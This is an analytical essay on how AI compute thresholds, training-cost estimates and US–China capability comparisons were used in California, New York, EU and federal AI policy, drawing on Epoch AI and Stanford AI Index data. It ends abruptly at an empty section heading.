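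If the trackers influenced SB 53, they most likely did so through the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025. Newsom had turned to the report's lead authors for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, co-directs Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index. The report advised lawmakers to design thresholds around the goals of each policy. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, expanded SB 53 the next month and kept the 10^26 threshold. The report may well have shaped the bill's transparency duties, but neither it nor Li's role explains the threshold, which was already in SB 1047.

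### The first models above the line

By Epoch's estimates, Grok-3 was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10^26. Some closed models may have passed 10^26 earlier without their developers disclosing it, and Epoch has no estimate for several of the largest.

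The official's prediction about the next generation was therefore right, but the crossing came later than the growth curve suggested. At fourfold annual growth from GPT-4, a model would have reached the threshold in spring 2024. Grok-3 arrived about ten months after that and used almost five times the threshold amount. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok-3 still averaged about fivefold a year, close to the curve's rate. The curve was a poor guide to the date because companies train their largest models at irregular intervals, often after building a new cluster.

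The order could still have applied to Grok-3 before its release. It covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have done much of the work on the model while the order was in force. BIS treats companies' reports as confidential, so there is no public record of whether xAI notified the agency.

After the revocation, no federal rule required a company to report a model because it had passed 10^26 operations. California filled part of the gap in January 2026. Wiener had introduced a bill with the same threshold a year before Grok-3's release, so Grok-3 passing the threshold cannot be why California chose it.

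In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations meant the government would get notice of models that did not yet exist. By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the same threshold covered models already on sale. Assuming the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.5 times a year, California's threshold would have had to be about 1.8 × 10^27 operations to be as far ahead of that run as Biden's had been. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, would need a threshold of about 1.2 × 10^28.

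### Why later laws test revenue

SB 53 places some transparency duties on anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million must also publish and maintain a company-wide safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. In New York, the amendments replaced the cost test with a revenue test, also set at $500 million.

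The Commerce rule helps to explain the change. When BIS's lawyers certified that the rule would spare small businesses, they treated compute as a sign of a company's size as well as of a model's capabilities. That was reasonable in 2024, but at the $7 million that Erben and colleagues cite for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 costs about $70 million, and the price is still falling. Heim counts the focus on well-resourced companies among the advantages of compute thresholds and concedes that cheaper computing weakens it. A revenue test restores that focus by measuring a company's size directly.

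Revenue is also easier to verify than compute. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts and taxes, while estimating compute can require guessing a cluster's utilisation. A regulator could identify most of the companies above $500 million without an estimate from Epoch, although it would still need to know which of them had trained a model above 10^26 operations.

However, a company's revenue has little to do with what its model can do. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product to sell. That would pay for 14 training runs at the threshold, at $70 million each. Yet a company with no sales would not face the fuller duties in California. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the state's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant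 catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

### Keeping a number from 2023

Supporters of a fixed threshold value its certainty. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticise the use of compute, want a clear criterion, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law covered them. Companies also avoid a separate calculation for each state when several states use the same number. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

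Growth in training compute is less of a problem for these laws than for the EU's. Epoch's median forecast is 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but they will come from far fewer developers, and California's revenue test limits the fuller duties to the largest of those. Because the line is meant to mark a level of danger, growth at the frontier is also no reason to raise it. Heim argues for the same reason that cheaper compute from more efficient hardware does not by itself justify a different threshold.

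Better algorithms are a harder problem for a fixed threshold. At the rates of improvement Epoch reports, a developer in January 2027 could use between 5 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match what 10^26 achieved in October 2023. If 10^26 was the right threshold for asking about dangerous capabilities in 2023, it is now too high by a factor of at least six. Distillation adds to the problem, because the new model benefits from the compute used to train the original, without repeating that computation.

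Critics also expect developers to train just below the line. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists raised this possibility with Henshall when the order came out. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a developer who stopped early to avoid regulation might release a less reliable model. Heim replies that such evasion is self-defeating, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. His reply holds for a given algorithm but weakens as algorithms improve, since a developer can then stay below 10^26 and lose little capability. xAI, at least, showed no sign of holding back, as both of its models passed the line by a wide margin.

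LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in its comments on the draft of the California report that an unchanged threshold could both cover large models that experience had shown to be manageable and miss smaller ones that had become dangerous. It wanted the report to put more emphasis on updating the threshold. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring the California Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027, whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. That assessment will need current figures on training compute, so the trackers' data could for the first time have a documented role in the threshold.

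The federal government has since moved to a different kind of test. Trump's June 2026 executive order directs security agencies and other departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). These agencies will use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the government's period of early access to such models fell from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30 in the final text.

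Testing for a dangerous ability addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because the test can cover a small model with strong hacking skills. It also removes the need to estimate training compute. But it lacks two advantages that Heim and Koessler claimed for compute, because the agencies cannot test a model until it has been trained and outsiders cannot check a classified score.

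## Training-cost estimates in EU guidance and American bills

Officials often explain a compute threshold by what a developer would spend to reach it. The European Commission does so in its guidance on the AI Act, and legislators in California and New York went further by writing $100 million into their bills. Money is more familiar than a count of operations, but the cost of a training run is harder to define. It depends on which chips the developer uses, whether it rents or owns them, and how much of the work before the final run is included.

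### Several prices for GPT-4

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the cost of training at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the work. For each model, they estimated the chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) and multiplied them by the price of renting such chips from cloud companies.

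The same researchers arrived at much lower figures in a fuller study. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million. They assumed that the developer owns its chips, which lose value as better ones come onto the market. The cost of a run is then the value the chips lose during training, plus electricity. The first part is:

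Cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run begins. The loss over a full year is 28 per cent, because the rate applies to a shrinking value.

The published $40 million cost of training GPT-4 counts only the share of the hardware's value used up during training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training started, they were worth about $420 million by then. A 91-day run uses up 8 per cent of that, or $34 million, and electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

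The rental method gives a higher estimate because a cloud company's price also covers its other expenses and profit. If OpenAI used 25,000 chips for 91 days, as in the earlier calculations, the Index's $78 million is $1.43 per chip-hour. Developers of leading models usually own their chips or negotiate private terms, so Cottier and colleagues expect public rental prices to overstate what these developers pay.

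On average, the rental method produces cost estimates about twice as high as the ownership method does. The ratio is similar for GPT-4 but more than six to one for Gemini Ultra, so the two methods disagree about which model cost more. Google trains its models on TPUs, chips that it designs and does not sell. The researchers assumed that one generation, the TPU v4, cost $5,176 per chip, which is between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,203 and the $12,119 that a comparable chip would sell for. An official who cited the Index to show that Google had outspent OpenAI would be relying on a rental price that Google did not pay.

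| What the figure counts | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Lost chip value and electricity, final run | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | $78 million | $191 million |
| Lost chip value, whole development | $90 million | No separate figure |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Shown only on a chart |

The 2024 Index labels GPT-4's bar "78,352,034", which is far more precise than the method allows. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index report* (2025) rounds to the nearest million dollars and lists GPT-4 at $79 million. The report still uses rental prices, although Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for frontier models wherever the data allow it. Stanford HAI knew of this advice, since it funded their study, two of its staff were co-authors, and the 2025 edition refers readers to the study for its method. Stanford HAI may have stayed with the rental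 method because it is simpler and keeps the editions comparable.

The two methods give much closer estimates for growth. Costs have risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 by the ownership method and 2.5-fold by the rental method. The Index's cost chart is therefore a better guide to the trend than to what any one company spent.

### What the final run leaves out

Both methods cover only the cost of the final training run. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and researchers' salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent.

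With hardware costs of $90 million over the whole project, those shares imply that developing GPT-4 cost $140 million to $190 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Stanford HAI quotes him shortly before giving its own figure of $78 million and does not explain the difference, but he may have counted more of the work. Even the whole-project estimate leaves out the data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

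More recent evidence suggests that the allowance for experiments was too small. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on research computing over a year with the estimated cost of their final training runs. They used documents that the companies had to publish when listing their shares in Hong Kong, and added an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

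| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Research computing therefore cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, compared with the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because a company's yearly spending includes basic research and models that it never released. The first range also measures spending, while the second measures operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so their share of operations is probably smaller than their share of spending.

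The individual percentages are uncertain too. Denain and Wu estimate that one MiniMax video model cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent without that family of models. But final runs remain a minority of the spending in every version of the calculation.

Stanford HAI similarly warns in the 2025 Index that its compute figures cover only the final run. The warning is ten pages before the main chart of training costs, so someone who copies only the chart will probably miss it.

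### The Commission's "tens of millions of Euros"

In a spring 2025 version of its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission wrote that training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, "is currently estimated to cost tens of millions of Euros". It cited Epoch AI's summary of the cost study.

That summary contains no such estimate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, describe their methods and the growth in costs, but do not price a run of 10^25 FLOP in the text. Commission staff could have worked it out from the costs of particular models. Dividing each cost by Epoch's compute estimate gives the following prices per 10^25 FLOP:

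- GPT-4 cost $37 million at rental prices, or $19 million with owned chips.
- Gemini Ultra cost $38 million at rental prices, or $6 million with owned chips.

Most of these results fit the Commission's wording, but they describe training runs from 2022 and 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a much lower figure in March 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which was then the newest. He assumed that developers would train in 8-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in only 8 bits. This makes the arithmetic less exact but doubles the H100's peak speed, to about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the calculation is:

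10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million

Clark then multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware faults, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. The next table leaves out this allowance and shows how the cost of 10^25 operations changes with the other assumptions.

| Chip and precision | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Origin of the assumptions |
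|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $7 million | Clark |
| A100, 16-bit | 60% | $0.80 | $12 million | Clark's second example |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $14 million | Clark, with the precision changed |
| H800, 16-bit | 25% | $2.25 | $25 million | Midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges |
| A100, 16-bit | 35% | $1.43 | $36 million | Chosen to match the Index's price for GPT-4 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about five. Precision accounts for a factor of two. The older A100 chip adds another factor of 2.3, even after allowing for its lower hourly price, and lower utilisation explains the rest. Clark priced a run that a well-organised company could start in 2024, while GPT-4's cost reflects hardware from two years earlier.

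The Commission's statement was still reasonable for many developers in 2025. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for MiniMax and Z.ai, which puts the cost between $12 million and $56 million. These figures are partly due to their assumption that the companies used the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. The developer of only one model in their sample reported training in 8-bit precision, so Clark's main assumption was optimistic for most companies.

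For a company that wants to know whether the law covers it, however, the lowest realistic cost matters more than the typical one. A start-up with a training budget of €8 million could read "tens of millions" and conclude that it was below the threshold, even though an efficient run on that budget could exceed it. The JRC's study of compute thresholds cites $7 million for a run at the threshold, so the estimate in the Commission's guidance is several times higher than the one in research for its own scientific service.

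Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than its legislators expected. The Commission wrote in 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 12 developers, which is more than a handful but far fewer than Clark seemed to expect.

Epoch's cost study counts as cited but not used in the Commission's document, because the legal test would be the same without it. The cost estimate helps readers picture how large the threshold is.

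### The $100 million test in California

The compute threshold in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was 10^26 operations. A press release on the California State Senate website described systems above it as ones that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The cost only explained the threshold there, but it later became part of California's legal test.

Senator Wiener then amended the bill to require both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. He announced the change at a public meeting and said, "We're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The amendment also removed a provision covering models trained with less compute if their developers expected them to be as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change "severely weakens" the bill. His criticism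 was reasonable, because the deleted provision was the part that accounted for better algorithms.

The bill's sponsors may have taken the $100 million from an estimate like Clark's, which was only a few months old and put the cost of 10^26 operations at $104 million. The Index's cost estimate for GPT-4 would imply about $370 million for a run of that size, and the ownership method about $190 million. But $100 million is also a round number, and Altman had already mentioned it in connection with GPT-4.

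In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the committee hearing of 18 June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. They cited an investment firm's blog post about Meta's Llama 3. For GPT-4's training data, they relied on leaked specifications posted on Twitter, which they warned might be unreliable. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 had used a fifth of the threshold amount and Gemini Ultra half. The staff therefore overstated how far the threshold was above existing models, and Epoch's public database would have given them a better comparison.

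The bill told developers to make their own reasonable estimate of training cost, based on average cloud prices when training began, which left them considerable discretion. The 2025 Index puts the training cost of Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and its training time at about 90 days. For Meta's 16,384 chips, that works out to $4.80 per chip-hour, more than twice Clark's $2. A run of slightly more than 10^26 operations on H100 chips in 8-bit precision would cost $69 million at Clark's price and $167 million at the Index's. Two developers with identical runs could therefore have been treated differently, with only one exempt from the start.

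Falling prices would have widened the exemption. Epoch estimates that hardware of a given performance becomes 30 per cent cheaper each year. If rental prices fall at the same rate, the computing that $100 million buys grows by 43 per cent a year. On Clark's other assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit precision would have cost $139 million in March 2024 and less than $100 million by early 2025. By January 2027, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations without reaching $100 million, or 4 × 10^26 in 8-bit precision.

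The amendment also raised the sum each year with general inflation, starting in 2026. This is the usual way to keep a legal sum from losing its value, but here it would have weakened the test further, because computing was becoming cheaper while other prices rose.

The bill would still have covered the largest developers, because their training runs grow four- to fivefold each year. The exemption would mainly have helped companies that later reached the same level for less money. This suited Wiener's aim of sparing start-ups, but it fits less well with a law about dangerous capabilities, because cheaper chips do not make a model safer.

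The committee's staff recognised part of this problem, noting that the legislature might have to change the $100 million figure if a run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and such models proved capable of causing critical harm. Under the bill, from 2027 a state agency could update the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. A model had to meet both to be covered, so if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 to keep up with better algorithms, a $10 million model would still have been exempt.

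A later version had the same weakness for modified models. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a covered model became a new covered model if someone trained it further using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. On Clark's assumptions, that much computing cost $21 million in 2024, and its price would fall below $10 million in about two years.

Opponents made the opposite criticism, that the test would not protect young companies because even they routinely spent more than $100 million on training. The Index's estimates provide little support for this claim. Of the 14 models in the 2025 edition's main cost chart, only Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2 cost more than $100 million. Only Grok-2 came from a young company, xAI, and none of the three used more than 10^26 operations in training, by Epoch's estimates.

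### New York's version and the change to revenue

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two conditions for a frontier model. The definition also covers any model that was distilled from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million, according to ETO AGORA's online copy of the text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*.

The act's duties applied to "large developers". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes these as developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The spending condition mattered only for companies that distilled other people's models, since a frontier model trained from scratch would have cost that much by itself. A company whose only model was a distilled one costing $6 million would have had no duties as a large developer, even if the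 model was as capable as the original.

Both states eventually replaced the cost of training with the developer's revenue. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to SB 53, again to avoid burdening small start-ups. SB 1047 had used the same sum for the cost of training one model. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53*, lists the threshold's increase to $500 million among the changes made in response to opponents' concerns.

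New York adopted the same test in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amending bill on the New York State Senate website defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations alone, so falling computing prices no longer affect which models count, and regulators don't have to decide whether a chip-hour costs $2 or $4.80.

### Training costs as an argument for public computing

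High training costs can also be used to argue for public spending. In the 2024 Index, Stanford HAI wrote that rising costs had "effectively excluded universities" from building their own leading models. It presented the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power and data, as a response. Two paragraphs later, it put the training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at "around $78 million and $191 million, respectively". Stanford could benefit from such a programme, but its point about cost is hard to dispute, since few universities could spend even $40 million on one experiment.

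The rental price is the right one for a university renting chips, though it leaves out the experiments that precede the training run. A government that builds its own cluster has to pay the purchase price up front, which for GPT-4's hardware was $800 million, about ten times the Index's figure of $78 million. The proposed CREATE AI Act would establish the research resource in law. If Congress passed it and wanted the resource to support training on that scale, a budget based on the Index's figure would be far too small.

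After one training run, a public cluster's chips would still be available for other projects for several years, and most academic research needs much less computing than GPT-4 did. The cost of a frontier model therefore shows why universities cannot match the large companies, but it is a poor guide to how much public computing they need. SB 1047 left that question open for CalCompute, its proposed public cluster, and called for consultants to study the existing supply of computing and estimate what a public platform would cost. SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute and gave the task to a consortium.

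### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. In 2025, many commentators treated this as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the hundreds of millions that American companies reportedly spent.

The $5.6 million figure is plausible for what it covers. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum pays for 2.8 million chip-hours. H800 chips running at the utilisation Denain and Wu assume could perform 1.5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, at most a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Much of the saving therefore came from the small size of the run.

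The closest comparison is with the Index's estimate of $79 million for GPT-4, which also covers one final run at rental prices. On that basis, V3 cost one-fourteenth as much. The 2025 Index, however, mentions DeepSeek's "about $6 million" just after Altman's $100 million for GPT-4 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that runs costing about $1 billion were under way. A reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek had cut costs by a factor of more than 100, but the three figures refer to models of very different sizes and may not cover the same expenses.

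Stanford HAI corrects this impression in a footnote, explaining that some reports dispute the $5.6 million figure because the true development cost would include salaries, research and equipment. The news report it links to puts DeepSeek's hardware spending at up to $500 million. Both figures can be right because the company can use the hardware for many models, just as an $800 million cluster is consistent with a $40 million cost for GPT-4.

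Denain and Wu's percentages allow a rough estimate between the two sums. If final runs were 10 to 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research computing, as at the other three companies, the computing behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $60 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may have divided its spending differently. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from their results and skip some experiments. In that case, even the full cost of V3 would not show what it costs to reach the same level first.

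### The 280-fold fall in the price of use

The 2025 Index contains another figure that readers can mistake for a training cost: the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. The Index reports that this price fell more than 280-fold. In November 2022, customers paid $20.00 per million tokens for a model that scored 64.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By October 2024, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, offered the same score for $0.07.

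Stanford HAI gives the period as "approximately 1.5 years", but those dates are 23 months apart. The error more than doubles the implied annual rate, because a 280-fold fall is a factor of about 43 a year over 18 months and about 19 a year over 23 months. The pace also depends heavily on the task, and Epoch's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

The figure measures what customers pay per token to use a trained model with a fixed level of ability, while the Index's chart of training costs follows new and more capable models. The same chapter can therefore show both a steep fall in prices and a rise in training costs, from $670 for the original Transformer in 2017 to $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

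The cost of training a model to a fixed level fell by much less than 280-fold. Chips became about 30 per cent cheaper each year, and better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Together, these rates give a fall of about 6-fold to 48-fold over 23 months. Someone who applied the 280-fold fall to training would expect a copy of GPT-4 to cost about $280,000 by late 2024, and a run of 10^26 operations to cost less than $400,000. A legislator who believed this would see little point in a $100 million test.

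A model that costs more to train can be cheaper to use. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI describes how developers "overtrain" models, training them on more data than would be efficient if training were the only expense. The extra training lets a smaller model reach a given score, and a smaller model needs less computing for every answer. A developer that expects many users may therefore spend more on training so that it can charge less per token.

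## Comparisons of the United States and China in Congress and at the Federal Reserve

American officials also want to know how far the United States is ahead of China, which trackers measure in several ways. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American developers in 2025 and 30 from Chinese developers, and found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent. Epoch AI has estimated that there was about five times as much computing capacity for AI in the United States as in China. An official could therefore cite a tracker to describe the American lead as tiny, moderate or very large, depending on the measure.

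### Notable models by country

In the 2025 Index, Stanford HAI counted 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European notable models for 2024. In the 2026 edition, it counted 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. A reader comparing the two editions would conclude that Chinese output doubled in a year while American output grew by a quarter.

That comparison is unreliable because Epoch added 37 models to its 2024 total between the two editions, raising it from 61 to 98. If the added models had the same mix of countries as the original 61, the revised figures for 2024 would be about 64 American models and 24 Chinese ones. American output would then have fallen by about a fifth in 2025, and Chinese output would have grown by a quarter. The real mix may be different, but revisions could still account for much of the apparent Chinese surge. A legislator could get a more reliable trend by taking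 both years from the same edition.

A count also gives every model equal weight, so a research model that qualified through its citations counts as much as Grok-3. In early 2025 this made little difference to the American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reported that American companies had helped to develop 338 of 476 notable models in Epoch's data (71 per cent) and had trained 18 of the 25 largest (72 per cent). The American share of notable models for 2025 alone is lower, at about 53 per cent of 95, but that does not show whether the country's share of the largest models has also fallen.

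### The performance gap

The gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 1.7 per cent in the 2025 Index to 2.7 per cent in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI nevertheless described the gap in 2026 as "effectively closed". Both figures look small enough to justify the phrase, but it leaves out the increase.

The percentages appear to be ratios of ratings on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one for chess players. The difference between two ratings, d, predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

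Leader's share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model 1,460, the American model should win about 56 per cent of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. That prediction depends only on the 40-point difference. Dividing 1,500 by 1,460 gives a "gap" of 2.7 per cent, but this percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions, and the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent.

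| Leader's rating | Runner-up's rating | Percentage gap | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,460 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 2,500 | 2,460 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 500 | 460 | 8.7% | 56% |
| 1,400 | 1,377 | 1.7% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 1,364 | 10% | 69% |

Temperatures have the same problem. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10 degrees, and the ratio is different in Fahrenheit. Readers are likely to mistake a gap of 2.7 per cent for a difference in test scores, and would then underestimate larger gaps too. If the leader is rated 1,500, a gap of 10 per cent means it wins more than two-thirds of the votes.

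The share of votes would be a better number to publish. A split of 56 to 44 means users prefer the Chinese model in more than two of every five comparisons, which is close by most standards. The earlier gap of 1.7 per cent corresponds to a split of 53 to 47 at ratings around 1,400.

Even a correct share of votes measures only what users notice when they compare two answers. A model that can work for hours on a programming project may win few extra votes for that ability when users compare short replies. The best American model could therefore be far ahead on difficult work but only slightly ahead on Arena.

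### What Congress received

The text of a House charter and two witnesses' written statements, all from hearings on AI in 2025 and 2026, does not include the model counts, the percentage gap or Epoch's capacity shares.

Turner Lee (2025), who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, cited the AI Index in two footnotes to her testimony before a House subcommittee on 17 September 2025. The first supports her statement that governments are spending billions on their own AI infrastructure and on training data in their own languages. The second follows her remark that some governments and businesses increasingly rely on autonomous models for important decisions. Both cite the whole 2025 report without a page number, so a member of Congress could not easily tell which chart or passage she meant.

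Turner Lee discussed competition with China as a competition for talent. She warned that cuts to research and threats to revoke visas were helping China to attract scientists, and noted that Chinese immigrants had founded eight of 48 leading American technology companies. She mainly argued that regulation and innovation can work together. Her testimony cites the Index, but her case for consumer protection and investment in talent would be the same without it.

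The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) is a charter, a background paper that prepares members for a hearing. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the witness at this hearing on 14 January 2026. The charter describes the administration's plan to advance American dominance in AI but does not measure how dominant the country is, and it cites neither tracker.

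The closest it comes to such a measure is mentioning three government supercomputers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, which it ranks among the world's fastest. Epoch's data would have given members a different picture of where American computing capacity lies. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier as the leading AI supercomputer of June 2023. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had almost 14 times Frontier's performance, and companies owned about 80 per cent of the capacity in the database, up from less than 40 per cent in 2019.

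Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, addressed the trackers' subject most directly. He testified on 16 April 2026 to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) wrote that Chinese models lag American ones "by several months or more" and that American models keep a clear lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks. The chart next to this passage comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

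Chan's "several months" and Stanford HAI's "effectively closed", which date from the same month, may describe the same lead even though they sound contradictory. If the best rating on Arena rises by 100 points a year, a model 40 points behind is about five months behind. Measuring the lead in months has the advantage that the scale's starting point does not affect the result, but the result still depends on the pace of progress and on whether the tests reflect the work that matters.

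Chan used company spending to compare the two countries' computing. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He concluded that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the race depended only on computing and reaching artificial general intelligence. But he argued that China was also racing for efficient models, wide adoption and robots. By his account, China is ahead in one of those races, since developers now download Chinese open models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

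Chan's testimony also includes a chart from the 2026 AI Index, which Stanford HAI had published that month. The chart appears between his discussion of export controls and his proposals for American industry, but the surrounding text does not mention it. The Index therefore counts as cited, as the term is used here, although Chan's written argument does not depend on the chart.

### Epoch's database of AI supercomputers

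The capacity shares appeared in a Federal Reserve publication. They come from the study by Pilz and colleagues, three of whom, including Lennart Heim, were affiliated with Epoch.

The researchers searched the web, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and Epoch's records of AI models. They included a system if it used chips suitable for AI and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the largest such system at the time. Their country shares rest on 470 systems. They added up each system's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which most of the systems support, and found the following totals for March 2025:

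- The United States had 9.1 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 75 per cent.
- China had 1.9 × 10^20, or about 15 per cent.
- The European Union had 5.6 × 10^19, or about 5 per cent.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They reached that range by comparing the chips in their records with estimates of total chip production and of the number of chips that large companies owned. Most of the missing capacity belongs to companies that have little reason to announce where their chips are.

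A small sample can still give accurate shares if it represents each country equally well. Opinion pollsters try to achieve this by choosing people at random, but this database contains the systems that somebody chose to publicise. Pilz and colleagues answer that they could check the country data against other sources. Using an estimate by the market research firm IDC, they put their coverage of Chinese capacity at 10 to 20 per cent, similar to that of American capacity.

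This is a reasonable defence of the general picture, but the range leaves room for a twofold difference between the two countries. Assume that the database covers 15 per cent of capacity in the rest of the world. The shares then change as follows:

- If it covers 20 per cent of American capacity and 10 per cent of Chinese capacity, the true shares are 63 per cent and 25 per cent.
- If it covers 10 per cent of American capacity and 20 per cent of Chinese capacity, the true shares are 84 per cent and 8 per cent.

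The American lead would be 2.5 to one in the first case and ten to one in the second. Both cases are extremes, and the United States is far ahead in each. But a policymaker estimating how much a new export rule might achieve would probably care which is closer to the truth.

The gaps in the database's coverage do not establish the direction of the error. It has almost no record of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. It includes only 3 per cent of the chips that ByteDance reportedly owns and none of Tencent's, compared with 43 per cent of Meta's. But it also covers less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs, which numbered more than four million by the estimate the researchers use.

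The comparison also depends on how computing power is measured. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but can match it on some tasks when a finished model answers users. There are about a million H20s, according to public reports, and the study counts none of them. A million H20s have the raw computing power of about 140,000 H100s, more than the 110,000 that the study records for all of China. They could equal several times as many H100s for serving users.

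China's share of the database rose from about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 per cent. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real or came from gaps in the data. An official who cited the fall as evidence that export controls on AI chips, first imposed in October 2022, had cut China's share would be relying on a peak that those gaps may have produced.

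### From a share of the sample to a share of the world

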